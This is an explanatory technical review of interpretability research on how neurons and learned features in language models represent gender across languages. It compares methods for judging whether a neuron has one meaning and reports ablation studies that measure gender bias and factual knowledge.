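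French possessives are even easier to misread, because they agree in gender with the thing owned rather than the owner. "Sa mère" can mean either "his mother" or "her mother", so "sa" doesn't always translate as "her". The list for neuron 6390 in Llama-3.1-8B includes another ambiguous word, "zijn", which is Dutch for both "his" and "to be". The possessive is the more likely reading because "his", "himself" and "jeho" are on the same list.

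In Chinese, 他 ("he") and 她 ("she") are both pronounced *tā*. They are different tokens in text, so their shared sound matters only indirectly, for example when someone typing by pronunciation picks the wrong character. Each character serves as both subject and object, unlike "he" and "she", so a neuron that separates "him" and "her" from "he" and "she" can't produce a spurious contrast between 他 and 她. But writers also use 他 for a person whose gender is unknown, so it is weaker evidence of masculinity than 她 is of femininity.

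Turkish and Finnish have no gendered pronouns. The Turkish "o" means "he", "she" or "it", and the Finnish "hän" means "he" or "she". A neuron that represents gender in every language could not promote a feminine pronoun in Turkish, so the lack of one among its promoted tokens is no evidence against a shared concept. It could still promote nouns such as "kadın" ("woman") and "kız" ("girl"). The token "Anne" would be ambiguous because it is both the Turkish word for "mother" and a first name.

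These languages are also useful for experiments. To translate "O bir hemşire" ("he or she is a nurse") into English, a model usually has to choose a gender that the Turkish sentence doesn't specify. Any gender neuron that fires must be responding to the job or to some default.

### The gender unit in an Italian model

An early study, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), found a clear token-side gender unit in an Italian LSTM, an older kind of network that processes one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The model had two layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and was trained on 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia.

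Italian adjectives agree with their nouns. After "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è" ("The boy next to the woman is"), the word for "short" must be the masculine "basso", not the feminine "bassa", even though the nearest noun is feminine. The model passed if it gave the correct form a higher probability. Lakretz and colleagues set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn to see which mattered most. They then removed the most important unit, the top two, and so on up to the top ten. To check that the result didn't depend on one training run, they repeated this on 19 more models that differed only in their random starting weights.

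Removing a single unit sharply reduced performance on average. Removing three reduced it to 0.56 for masculine subjects followed by a feminine noun and 0.52 for the reverse, where guessing would give 0.5. So three of the 1,300 units carried most of the information about the subject's gender across an intervening noun.

In the original model, the main gender unit is unit 1100, in the second layer. It stores the subject's gender until the adjective, regardless of the noun in between. Its output weights, one for each word in the vocabulary, form separate clusters for masculine and feminine adjective forms. Five arbitrary units plotted for comparison show no such separation.

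These weights are the LSTM's version of a token projection, and they are easier to trust than a transformer's because unit 1100 is in the last layer and connects directly to the output. Its activation times its weight for "bassa" is exactly what it adds to that word's logit at that step. The ablations also show that the model needs units of this kind.

The drop to near chance comes from removing three units and is an average over 20 models, so it doesn't measure what unit 1100 does alone. For comparison, removing only unit 815, the same model's main unit for singular and plural, reduced accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. The effect was much smaller for singular subjects followed by a plural noun.

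The study doesn't establish whether unit 1100 represents grammatical gender or the gender of the person a noun refers to. All twenty nouns refer to people, such as "fratello" ("brother") and "attrice" ("actress"), so the two always matched. The plotted weights are only for adjectives, so they don't show whether the unit also separates "lui" ("he") from "lei" ("she").

### French dresses and invented nouns

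*Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2025) helps with the first problem because its French sentences include nouns for objects. In "La robe avec le sac est bleue" ("The dress with the bag is blue"), "bleue" is feminine only because "robe" is, so a unit that tracks this agreement can't depend on anyone's sex.

They trained eight LSTMs of the same size as the Italian one and again set single units to zero. Each model had one to five critical units, and removing one could disrupt performance by more than 40% in some sentences with an intervening noun of the other gender. In the model they examined most closely, unit 1098 mattered for gender in general, unit 870 for gender in the plural, and unit 958 for tracking sentence structure. The same units were important for both adjectives and past participles ("tombée", "fallen"), so they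 weren't tied to one type of word.

Removing gender units damaged feminine agreement but left masculine agreement largely intact. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the masculine is a default built into the weights, while the feminine needs an explicit signal. The small model in the princess example seems to have a similar default. The Italian models, however, had a clear default for number, the singular, but none for gender, so a masculine default isn't inevitable, even in similar networks and closely related languages.

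Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models*, taught new French nouns to an LSTM and a 12-layer transformer. They made each new noun by averaging the vectors of two similar words with opposite genders, such as "bague" ("ring", feminine) and "bracelet" (masculine). They then showed the model one to ten sentences like "j'ai vu la" ("I saw the") followed by the new noun, and made a single training update to the word vectors only. Finally, they tested whether the model preferred the feminine "verte" or the masculine "vert" ("green") after the noun.

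Both models needed only one or two examples to apply the noun's gender in constructions where they hadn't seen the noun. They were less accurate for feminine nouns than for masculine ones, even after ten examples. Twenty-five native French speakers showed a masculine bias in a similar task.

Since the update changed only the word vectors, the models must already have had a general mechanism for agreement that could use the new noun's vector. The experiment doesn't show whether that mechanism depends on a few neurons in the transformer, as it does in the LSTMs. The update also changed the transformer's vector for "le", the masculine article, even when the training sentences didn't contain it, so a noun's gender may be stored partly in the vectors of related words.

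### Shared directions in multilingual transformers

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that large transformers use shared representations of gender across languages. The researchers compared Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, with Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. For each language, they trained a simple classifier to recognise grammatical gender from the residual stream at layer 16. They also trained sparse autoencoders on that layer and picked out the 32 features that most influenced each classifier.

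Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Across the grammatical concepts in the study, up to half of the top features were the same from one language to another, and the amount of overlap was similar in the two models even though they were trained on different text. When the researchers removed every feature that at least two languages shared, average classifier accuracy in Llama 3 fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. Some features weren't specific to gender. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6% of their features, perhaps because many languages mark both with a single word ending.

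A classifier only shows that gender information is present, so Brinkmann and colleagues also steered the models' translations. They set one feature to a multiple of its highest recorded activation while the model translated between English, French and German. This was often enough to change the output for some concepts, for instance from a feminine pronoun to a masculine one, but often not for others. They had to adjust the strength for each language and concept, and some attempts produced nonsense. Some features that strongly influenced a classifier seemed to have little effect on the text the model wrote.

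These results support a shared concept of gender in the middle of the model, but they concern directions in the residual stream. A shared direction doesn't require shared neurons, since separate neurons for French and German could both write to it.

Studies of neurons themselves give weaker evidence of sharing between languages. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared the neurons associated with social bias in four languages and found them largely distinct in all three models it tested. The overlap was greater between languages with plenty of training text. This is compatible with Brinkmann and colleagues' findings, because stereotypes differ between cultures even when the rules of agreement may not. But it makes it risky to assume that the neurons linking "nurse" to "she" in English will also produce the stereotype in another language. *Shared Circuits for Shared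 Grammar* (2026) finds partly shared circuits for subject-verb agreement, but that agreement involves person and number, not gender.

How well gender transfers between two languages may depend on how similar their gender categories are. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) studies Spanish and French, whose nouns are all either masculine or feminine. It cites earlier evidence that similar gender categories matter more for transfer than common ancestry, and notes that its own results may partly reflect the match between the two languages' gender systems. If so, Spanish and French are an easy case, and a shared list for Spanish and German, which also has neuter nouns, would be more informative.

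### Late gender features in Gemma-2-2B

If language-specific neurons turn a shared concept into the right words, they should be near the end of the model. *Micro-experiment*, a short forum post about Gemma-2-2B, offers some informal evidence. It uses Neuronpedia to trace which features, again learned features rather than neurons, led the model to continue "John was a young" with "man" and "Mary was a young" with "woman".

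Counting only features with a sizeable effect, gender features supplied 73.8% of the activation behind "woman" but only 28.8% of that behind "man". Lowering the female features slightly (−0.1 on the tool's scale) changed "woman" to "man", but lowering the male features by five or ten times as much did not produce a female noun. The author concludes that male is the default in this model, which fits the results for the princess sentence and the French LSTMs. However, the steering was fairly crude, since raising the male features by 0.5 led the model to describe John as a young, energetic cat.

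Most of the gender features were in the last four to six of the model's 26 layers. The author initially guesses that the model makes one assumption about gender regardless of language, and that a few late components add the right pronouns and word endings. Alternatively, the model might handle gender largely separately for each language, which would put more of the components involved in the late layers. The author thinks the layer result perhaps lends some support to this second hypothesis, but notes that it is weaker evidence in such a small model.

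Even that may overstate the evidence for the second hypothesis. The tracing started from the words "woman" and "man", and the features that act most directly on an output word tend to be in late layers whichever hypothesis is true. You and colleagues selected neurons by what activates them and found most of them in the earliest layers. Both prompts were also in English, so they can't show whether another language uses the same features.

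The author tried German, Spanish and French, but later advised readers to ignore that discussion. The German prompt ended in "ein junger" ("a young"), which already requires a masculine noun, so the absence of female continuations was uninformative. Commenters couldn't easily find a better prompt because German inflects many words for gender.

Turkish avoids this problem. In "Mary genç bir" ("Mary is a young") and "John genç bir" ("John is a young"), only the name indicates gender, and the likely next words include "kadın" ("woman") and "adam" ("man"). Finding the same active features as in the English prompts would favour the first hypothesis, while finding mostly different ones would favour the second. Replacing the name with "o" ("he" or "she") would then test whether the model still favours "adam" when the sentence gives no clue to gender.

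## Whether one neuron carries one meaning

A label like "feminine pronoun neuron" assumes that the neuron represents one concept. Suppose a neuron's top tokens are "she", "actress", "nurse" and "skirt". It could represent women, several separate concepts, or whatever the training text associates with women. Which description fits depends partly on how the neuron behaves and partly on what counts as a single concept, and researchers disagreed about both in 2026.

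### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains how two neurons could represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 might mean "dog", and activations of 1 and 0.5 might mean "apple". This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, but if "dog" and "heart" do, the combination may register as "apple". Anthropic researchers tested the idea on a network that had to store 400 features in 30 neurons.

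If language models work this way, a neuron that promotes "she" might also promote an unrelated word such as "gearbox". Early measurements found few interpretable neurons. Cammarata recalls that in a 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

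The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 output vectors in a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, so the vectors can't all be orthogonal, but each neuron could still have only one meaning. A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer doesn't recognise its concept. A comment on the post gives the example of a neuron that responds to entropy. It fires more when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, which would seem unrelated to someone who had never heard of entropy.

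### The evidence for one main job

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots, while about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. A neuron for "she" could similarly branch out to "actress" and then to "nurse".

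Part of Cammarata's case comes from image models. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after architectural improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged. When Cammarata trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones. One neuron might respond to cars in general, where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If language models do the same, a small one might have a single neuron for feminine words, while a large one might have separate neurons for feminine pronouns, relatives and job titles.

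The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included. A neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. The measuring tool also made mistakes because it used only the preceding text. It counted some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated when the neuron was predicting the word "boat". In the samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when they fired strongly, but these samples were small. "Not an arbitrary mixture" is also a weaker claim than "one meaning", since the invented neuron with "she" and "nurse" would easily count as not arbitrary.

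Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's functions by its connections. They trace which earlier neurons caused each of many activations and which later neurons it affected, then group activations with similar connections into modes. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their effect. One exception is a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes, perhaps because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado".

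Tigges and colleagues also tested whether short descriptions capture what the neurons do. A model given only a neuron's description estimated the neuron's activation at each token. Where the neuron fired strongly, replacing the real activations with these estimates undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token sample. They still consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

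Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by what they add to the stream, as with the John neuron. Their figure of about 1% or fewer covers cases where a neuron adds two *unrelated* concepts at once, so it probably wouldn't include a neuron that adds "she" and "actress". They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. So a meaning can depend on many neurons even if every neuron has only one meaning.

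### Neurons compared with autoencoder features

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they expected the learned features to give simpler explanations than neurons. Arora and colleagues tested this by counting how many units of each kind it takes to explain the same behaviour. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find the important units and another 40 pairs to test them.

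Let $m$ be the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. A set of units $C$ is faithful if it is enough to produce the behaviour when every other unit is fixed at its average activation:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. In an invented example, if $m$ is 4 for the full model, 0 with all units fixed and 3.8 with all units fixed except those in $C$, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second test fixes only the units in $C$. If $C$ includes everything important, the result should be close to 0.

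About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and autoencoder features needed circuits of about the same size. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output, which required circuits about 100 times as large, instead of its hidden units. When units were ranked with integrated gradients, which Veloso and Schütze also use, neurons still did slightly worse than features. The difference disappeared when units were ranked with RelP, a method that simplifies the model's nonlinear steps in much the same way as the R-lens.

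Two hundred polysemantic neurons could also produce the right verb, so needing few neurons doesn't show that each has one meaning. Experiments on individual neurons give stronger evidence. Arora and colleagues changed the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, this alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron's description, from the database by Choi and colleagues, refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. But the readable diagram for the Dallas question has only 23 neurons, which the researchers picked by hand from 257 because their descriptions were particularly meaningful.

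Descriptions can also make a simple neuron look complicated. The negative pole of neuron 10436 in layer 28 contributes to the answer when two numbers add up to a number ending in 7. Its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents. "Numbers ending in 7" covers both uses, even though addition and presidential history seem unrelated.

Something similar may be true of neuron 6072 in layer 31, which is in the circuit for subject-verb agreement. The description of its negative pole mentions occurrences of "and" or "she". A verb often follows either word, and the neuron helps determine whether the model predicts "has" or "have". It may therefore have a single grammatical function unrelated to gender, even though "she" makes the description seem partly about women. Checking which verb forms it promotes would help settle the question.

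Autoencoder features still leave open what counts as one concept. A larger autoencoder often splits a broad feature into several narrow ones, so a feature for feminine words might become separate features for "she" and "actress". The number of concepts then depends partly on the size of the autoencoder.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues also argue that neurons are sparse, meaning only a few matter at a time. When they set all but the strongest expert neurons to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than the same 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every token goes through all their feed-forward neurons, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

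In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed went up:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
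| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This makes it harder to explain everything a large model does at one token, but it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%. A model might need 286,000 neurons that each have one meaning. If larger models have more specialised neurons, as Cammarata found in image networks, that alone might well raise the number needed. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90%.

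Another inneratom-ai finding is a bigger problem for the idea that each neuron has one meaning. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, perhaps because each expert receives only certain tokens. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens as when the model's own routing did. For example, if an expert received only words about people in films, a neuron there that fired on "actress" might look like a neuron for women, although it had never received "nurse" or "queen". inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

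The choice of test text has a similar effect in any model. In a response to Cammarata and to Tigges and colleagues, testingthewaters points out that researchers want interpretability largely to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. A neuron with one function in ordinary web text may have another in text outside the sample.

### Do weak and strong activations mean different things?

The two poles of a gated neuron can serve different functions. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose a finer division, with different strengths of activation corresponding to different concepts. They found that even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept also responded to others, but each concept tended to produce activations in its own, roughly bell-shaped range, with little overlap between concepts. Changing a neuron only when its activation fell within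 one concept's range did much less damage to other concepts, and to the model in general, than switching the neuron off completely.

Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation averages 2 after "actress" and 0.8 after "nurse", each with a standard deviation of 0.3. A threshold of 1.4 is two standard deviations from each average, so it would misclassify only about 2% of cases. A researcher could then remove the neuron's response to "nurse" and keep its response to "actress".

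The neuron could still have one meaning. Its activation could measure how strongly the text suggests a woman, which "actress" does by definition and "nurse" only by association. The token list is the same in both ranges because the output vector doesn't change. If the normalisation is also the same, the neuron changes every logit 2.5 times as much after "actress" as after "nurse". Later layers may still respond differently to a large output from the neuron than to a small one.

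The ranges also depend on which concepts the researchers compare. Two sets of examples may produce clearly separate activations, even though many other things in ordinary text produce activations in the same ranges. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes a more open-ended approach, arguing that a single description of a neuron with several activation patterns will be too vague. It uses AI agents that repeatedly revise their descriptions to fit the neuron's activations more precisely.

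### How ROTATE splits a neuron

ROTATE, a method by Avrahamy and colleagues, looks for several meanings in a neuron's weights without running text through the model. It starts from their finding that neurons with one clear concept tend to have token projections with high kurtosis. If a neuron's token list is mixed, vectors close to the neuron's own may have cleaner lists.

To find one, ROTATE reflects the neuron's vector $v_k$ in a mirror, which changes its direction but not its length:

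$$q = v_k - 2\,\frac{h\cdot v_k}{\|h\|^2}\,h$$

The vector $h$ sets the angle of the mirror. ROTATE adjusts it step by step to minimise

$$-\lambda \log\big(1+\text{Kurt}(q)\big) + 1 - \cos(q, v_k)$$

where $\text{Kurt}(q)$ is the kurtosis of $q$'s token projection. The first term rewards a list in which a few tokens stand out sharply. The rest penalises moving away from the original neuron, since otherwise the method could choose any vector with a clean list. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vector a vocabulary channel.

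Suppose a neuron gives ten feminine pronoun tokens and ten nursing tokens a score of 1 each. The other scores in a vocabulary of 50,000 scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The kurtosis is then about 6.5. If the two groups depend on perpendicular parts of the vector, turning it fully towards the pronouns raises their scores to about 1.41 and lowers the nursing scores to 0. The kurtosis rises to about 10.2, because fourth powers reward a few large scores over many moderate ones. The cosine with the original falls to 0.71, which costs 0.29, while the gain is 0.40 times $\lambda$. The move is therefore worthwhile if $\lambda$ is above about 0.73. (All these numbers are invented.)

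To avoid finding the same channel twice, ROTATE masks the tokens that stand out most in each channel before searching for the next. It also masks known "glitch tokens", whose unusual vectors would otherwise attract the search. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 rounds for each vector, and the combined channels pointed in nearly the same direction as the original vector (a cosine above 0.95).

### Do the channels match what neurons do?

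Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For the input side, they split each neuron's gate vector into channels and had a language model describe each channel from its top tokens and best-matching passages.

A language model then wrote 40 passages that fit a channel's description and 40 that didn't. The channel counted as faithful if the neuron fired significantly more on the fitting passages. In a separate test of completeness, a language model saw a passage that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five, which would give 20% by guessing. For comparison, the researchers selected the autoencoder features that best matched each gate vector:

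| Model and layer | Faithful: ROTATE | Faithful: best autoencoder result | Faithful: random | Correct matches: ROTATE | Correct matches: best autoencoder result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% |

ROTATE did better everywhere, although more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the first test. An ablation experiment gave clearer results. Removing the channel that best matched a passage reduced the neuron's activation on that passage to nearly zero but had little effect on passages that matched other channels. So one neuron can respond to different passages through separable parts of its gate vector.

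Token lists come from the output vector, where the evidence is weaker. Avrahamy and colleagues inserted the vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat whatever it is given, such as "cat → cat", and recorded the words it produced. Removing a channel from the vector made that channel's top 50 tokens 87–90% less frequent. Removing a different channel made them 14–24% more frequent on average, with large variation. The drop is not very surprising, because removing a channel removes the direction that points to its top tokens. The small effect on other channels is better evidence that the channels can be separated.

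An output vector's channels also always act together. If the invented neuron had one channel for "she" and another for "syringe", it would promote both words whenever it fired with the right sign. This seems to conflict with Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. Most likely, many of a neuron's channels are related, so the number of channels is not the number of meanings. Masking can even force channels to be related, because once "she" and "her" are masked, "actress" and "waitress" may form the next channel.

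ROTATE doesn't necessarily separate genders either. Kurtosis treats high and low scores alike, so a channel with "she" at one end and "he" at the other can have very high kurtosis. If random mixtures of output vectors split into equally clean channels for pronouns and job titles, we would learn little about the original neurons from the channels.

The method is still useful for finding what other descriptions miss. Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channels of 150 Llama neurons into descriptions and compared them with those by Choi and colleagues. On passages that ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, a language model chose the new descriptions in 63–69% of comparisons. Stereotypes could easily appear only in that range. If a neuron's top 100 passages are all about women and "nurse" appears only further down, a description based on the strongest passages won't include it.

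### "She", "actress", "nurse" and "skirt"

The methods would count the meanings of the invented neuron differently:

| What counts as one thing | How many meanings the neuron has |
|---|---|
| One main job with related offshoots (Cammarata) | One, if "nurse" and "skirt" count as offshoots of "woman" |
| The same connections to other neurons (Tigges and colleagues) | One if the same neurons activate it in every case, or more if medical neurons activate it for "nurse" |
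| No unrelated concepts added together (Shone and Dunlap) | Probably one, since all four words are associated with women |
| A single range of activations (Haider and colleagues) | More than one if "actress" and "nurse" produce separate ranges |
| A single clean token direction (Avrahamy and colleagues) | Possibly several, such as pronouns, jobs and clothes |

Reading more of the token list would narrow down the possibilities. If "nanny", "midwife" and "secretary" also have high scores, "nurse" is probably there because of its association with women. If "hospital", "syringe" and "surgeon" do, the neuron probably relates to medicine. Similarly, if "skirt" appears with "lipstick" and "handbag", that would suggest an association with women, while "trousers" and "hem" would suggest clothing in general.

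"Nurse" could also appear even if the neuron only separated "she" from "he", because the unembedding row for "nurse" may be more similar to the row for "she" than to the row for "he". The correction for similar rows, described above for "John" and for Spanish pronouns, can test this. If the neuron's score for "nurse" falls to almost zero after the correction, the stereotype is in the unembedding matrix and not in the neuron's own vector.

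"One concept" and "a stereotype" can also both correctly describe the same neuron. A neuron that only promotes anything associated with women would count as clean by Cammarata's standard, yet it would still make "nurse" more likely after a woman's name. Switching it off would weaken that stereotype but also make "she" less likely after "sister". Veloso and Schütze found this kind of entanglement with *GKnow*.

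## What happens when gender neurons are switched off or pushed

A token list shows which words a neuron should affect, and experiments on the running model can test whether it does. If a neuron promotes "she", switching it off (ablation) should make "she" less likely wherever the neuron was firing and change little else. Pushing the neuron, by raising its activation or adding its output vector to the residual stream (steering), should make "she" more likely.

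In the best-known early study of this kind on gender, Vig and colleagues (2020) used causal mediation analysis. They ran a model on two versions of a sentence that differed in one word, copied a neuron's activation from one run into the other, and measured how much the pronoun prediction changed. Later studies have mostly set activations to zero instead, often to try to remove gender bias.

### What to expect if the list is right

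Suppose an experimenter replaces a neuron's activation $m_k$ with another value, $r$. If the rest of the model doesn't react, the gap between the two pronouns' logits changes by

$$\Delta(z_{\text{she}} - z_{\text{he}}) = c\,(r - m_k)\,(s_{\text{she}} - s_{\text{he}})$$

where $c$ is the normalisation factor and $s$ is a token's score. The table applies this to the invented neuron from the four-token example, which has a contrast score of 1.6. It keeps $c$ at 1/4 and assumes an average activation of 0.5:

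| Normal activation (invented) | Set to zero | Set to the average | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| −1 | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Zeroing this neuron makes "she" less likely in some sentences and more likely in others, so its effect could average out to nearly zero over many sentences even though the token list is correct. Setting the neuron to its average activation changes the prediction even where the neuron was inactive. Doubling the activation adds what zeroing would remove, which makes it a natural way to push a neuron. Steering with a fixed multiple of the output vector adds the same amount whatever the neuron's activation.

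Four recent studies switch off whole sets of neurons related to gender or other demographic groups, then measure bias, word choice or general ability. None reports switching off a single neuron with a published list of gendered tokens, such as neuron 6458 in Olmo-7B, and none pushes a neuron beyond its natural activation. Their results therefore show whether the sets of neurons matter, but only indirectly whether the token lists are right.

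### General neurons and fifty selected neurons

Yu and Ananiadou switched off neurons 7003 and 4090 in layer 2 of Llama-7B, the general neurons that fire at the start token. This ruined the model's arithmetic and also cut its reading comprehension accuracy from 63.5% to 31.5%.

On the prompt "3+5=", the damage changed the model's answer from 8 to 1. Neuron 5769 in layer 19 has "eight", "VIII" and "8" among its top tokens, and its activation fell from 3.79 to 0.48. Two neurons in layers 11 and 12 have "five" and "three" in their lists, and their activations changed sign. The token lists of all these neurons stayed the same but no longer described what the neurons were doing for this prompt. By contrast, editing neuron 2026 in layer 4, which the search had found with the nurse sentence, changed the activations of the "five" and "three" neurons by only 0.8% on average, and the model still answered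 8.

Yu and Ananiadou then edited 50 neurons at a time and compared several ways of choosing them. They measured bias on two sets of sentences. StereoSet offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a nonsensical version of each sentence, and its combined score is

$$\text{ICAT} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}$$

where $L$ is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful version to the nonsensical one, and $S$ is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype. A perfect model scores 100. WinoGender has pairs of sentences that differ in gender, and the measure is the gap in how unlikely the model finds them.

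| How the 50 neurons were chosen (Llama-7B) | StereoSet score (higher is better) | WinoGender gap (lower is better) | Science questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 58.5 | 0.95 | 70.7% | 51.9% |
| Yu and Ananiadou's full method | 61.6 | 0.81 | 70.5% | 52.0% |
| Logit-lens score for the predicted word | 59.1 | 0.95 | 70.5% | 52.0% |
| Largest activations | 62.8 | 1.16 | 50.7% | 7.2% |
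| Contribution to the word, plus match with attention neurons | 70.4 | 0.73 | 25.4% | 2.0% |

The full method, which excludes general neurons, reduced bias slightly with almost no loss of performance. The model with the best bias scores in the table, however, could barely answer questions. The same happened in Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama, where editing the neurons with the largest activations shrank the WinoGender gap from 1.16 to 0.13 but cut accuracy on science questions from 73.2% to 22.8%. Such damage can lower bias scores because a model that can no longer process a sentence is unlikely to favor "he" or "she" in it.

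Intervening on the neurons chosen with the logit lens barely changed either bias score. This isn't strong evidence against token lists, because the logit-lens score, unlike a contrast score, also selects neurons that promote "woman" and "man" equally.

### Stereotypes and facts weaken together

Yu and Ananiadou checked reading, arithmetic, science and everyday reasoning for side effects, but not whether the model still knew that a sister is a "she". Veloso and Schütze did. They took the 10 or 50 neurons that contributed most to prompts such as "The gender of the nurse is? Answer:" and set them to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. They then compared three possible answers to each test prompt: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person"). The figures are each answer's share of the three, in per cent:

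| Model and prompts | Neurons zeroed | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotypes | 0 | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama, stereotypes | 50 | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama, facts | 0 | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama, facts | 50 | 79.9 | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| Olmo, stereotypes | 0 | 63.7 | 26.6 | 9.7 |
| Olmo, stereotypes | 50 | 56.3 | 31.1 | 12.6 |
| Olmo, facts | 0 | 90.1 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
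| Olmo, facts | 50 | 82.8 | 13.5 | 3.7 |

In Llama, the stereotyped answer lost 21 points and the anti-stereotyped answer lost 5, and the neutral word gained all the points they lost. Between the two genders, the intervention weakened the preference for the expected one more on facts than on stereotypes. Llama's ratio of expected to opposite fell from 12.8 to 6.5 for facts but only from 2.3 to 2.0 for stereotypes. Olmo's fell from 11.3 to 6.1 for facts and from 2.4 to 1.8 for stereotypes. These are ratios of averages and so only rough, but they are a problem for anyone hoping to remove stereotypes this way, because Veloso and Schütze had selected the neurons on stereotype prompts.

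Results were similar on DiFair, a set of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit that measures the gap in probability between the most likely masculine word and the most likely feminine word. Zeroing 50 neurons in Llama shrank the gap by about two thirds both in sentences with a gender cue, where there should be a gap (from 45.6 to 15.3 points), and in sentences without a cue, where there shouldn't (from 6.5 to 2.2 points). In Olmo, both gaps shrank by roughly half.

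A benchmark that tests only stereotypes can't detect this. On StereoSet, Olmo's preference for the stereotyped word fell from 65.6% to 61.4%, which would look like a modest success on its own.

Veloso and Schütze also zeroed 50 random neurons in Llama. This changed the shares by at most 0.02 points, so the damage doesn't come from removing just any 50 neurons. It is a weak test, though, because a random neuron does very little in most sentences. In another experiment, they zeroed neurons that were in the set for stereotypes but not in the sets for other cues. Even zeroing 50 of these changed no final answers, and the stereotyped answer's share rose by 0.3 points. So the neurons that matter for stereotypes seem to be mostly the ones that matter for facts. However, the highest-ranked neurons are also the most likely to be in several sets, so the neurons found only in the stereotype set were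 probably weak to begin with.

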